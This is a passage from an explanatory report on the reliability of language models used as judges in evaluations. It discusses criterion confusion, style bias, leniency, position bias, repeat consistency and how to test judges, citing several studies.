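Changing the prompt did not reliably stop the judge from confusing the criteria. Telling it to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list problems before scoring, or to check its own verdict, helped somewhat but not reliably. Defining the criterion in detail worked about as well as just naming it. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right score, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged.

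One possible remedy, taken from the RankME experiment, is to withhold the source text from the grammar judge, which doesn't need it. A grammatical summary can still misstate its source, but a judge usually can't find the conflict without comparing the two texts. The audit could therefore keep such errors out of the judge's view, but not misspellings, which every judge has to see.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long obsolete, and newer judges probably separate the criteria better, but they may not do so fully. The 2026 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges usually gave the same verdict when researchers reversed a criterion's meaning.

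Style can dominate a judge's overall verdict as well. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had four judges compare models' replies with a baseline model's, both overall and on five criteria. They then correlated the models' overall scores with their scores on each criterion.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
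| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations alone don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because better models may also write better. So the researchers altered one model's replies. Changing an important fact in each reply lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the replies in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The sarcastic rewrite was a larger change, since it affected every sentence and the false fact affected only one. Even so, a user who acts on a false answer may be harmed more than one who gets a rude answer.

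In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret what mathematics teachers meant in interviews, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. When whole models were compared, the judge's coherence score matched people's combined ratings better than its correctness or faithfulness scores did. The correctness and faithfulness scores diverged from human ratings especially when an interpretation was not literal.

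That comparison covers only five models, and one of them often stopped in the middle of a sentence. This may explain the result, since unfinished sentences would both lower the model's coherence score and annoy human readers.

### Consistent judges and correct judges

Model judges do best when they can compare a reply with a verified answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, along with a chatbot's answers and the correct ones, and asked whether each of the chatbot's answers was right. The models judged correctly 96.5% of the time on average. Such a judge could avoid the mistake of the grading software that rejected correct physics answers because they had a different form.

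The 96.5% is partly a result of how the reference labels were chosen. If at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed about an answer, their verdict became the reference label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and the researchers decided only the other 47 by hand. A mistake shared by nearly all the set-ups would therefore have counted as correct.

Judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. The researchers measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching to another model changed this share by up to 56 percentage points. Two audits of the same chatbot could report different error rates if one used a lenient judge and the other a strict one.

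There is good evidence that model judges agree with one another more than people do. Anand compared raters on SummEval, a set of summaries from 16 systems that experts and crowd workers had scored. The comparison divided the raters' disagreement about which systems were better by the size of the differences between the systems. This ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, so two model judges were about as reliable as three experts. Anand warns that the comparison covers one criterion on an old test, which probably makes the judges look better than they are.

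Model judges look less reliable when they repeat a single close decision. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two replies 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The replies were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied between repeats, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever reply came first. The result is compatible with Anand's, because random changes in single verdicts tend to cancel out when a judge scores a system on many texts.

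Stored answers can also distort tests of consistency. When Anand first repeated requests to the judges, 99.8% of the repeats returned a stored copy of the earlier answer. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

Scoring more replies doesn't remove a judge's lasting preference for particular systems. With one judge, reliability can't exceed

S / (S + J),

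where S is the variance in scores that comes from differences between systems, and J is the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. The number of replies does not appear in the formula. For MT-Bench, a widely used set of prompts, the limit was 0.80 with current judges. Adding another judge lowers the effect of J, especially if the second judge comes from a different developer, because models from the same family tend to agree.

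A better rubric can help more than adding judges. In a matched comparison, MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Asking which of two replies was better raised the limit for a single judge to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

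None of these improvements makes the verdicts correct. A judge that scored replies only by length would be perfectly consistent, and length accounted for 13% to 17% of the differences between systems on the public tests that Anand examined. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' verdict only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified the top three systems in the human ranking 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

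The experts could be wrong too, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that the judges made mistakes. Auditors can settle disagreements about accuracy by checking the claims, and disagreements about intent by asking the users. Coherence has no such outside standard, but researchers can add a logical flaw to a reply and see whether the judge detects it.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing judges in two stages. The first adds typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's instructions, which shouldn't change how it scores. The second compares the judge with people, but only if it passed the first. An audit that reports separate criteria also needs a test like the one by Hu and colleagues, in which a "therefore" before a conclusion that doesn't follow should lower the coherence score without changing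 the accuracy score.
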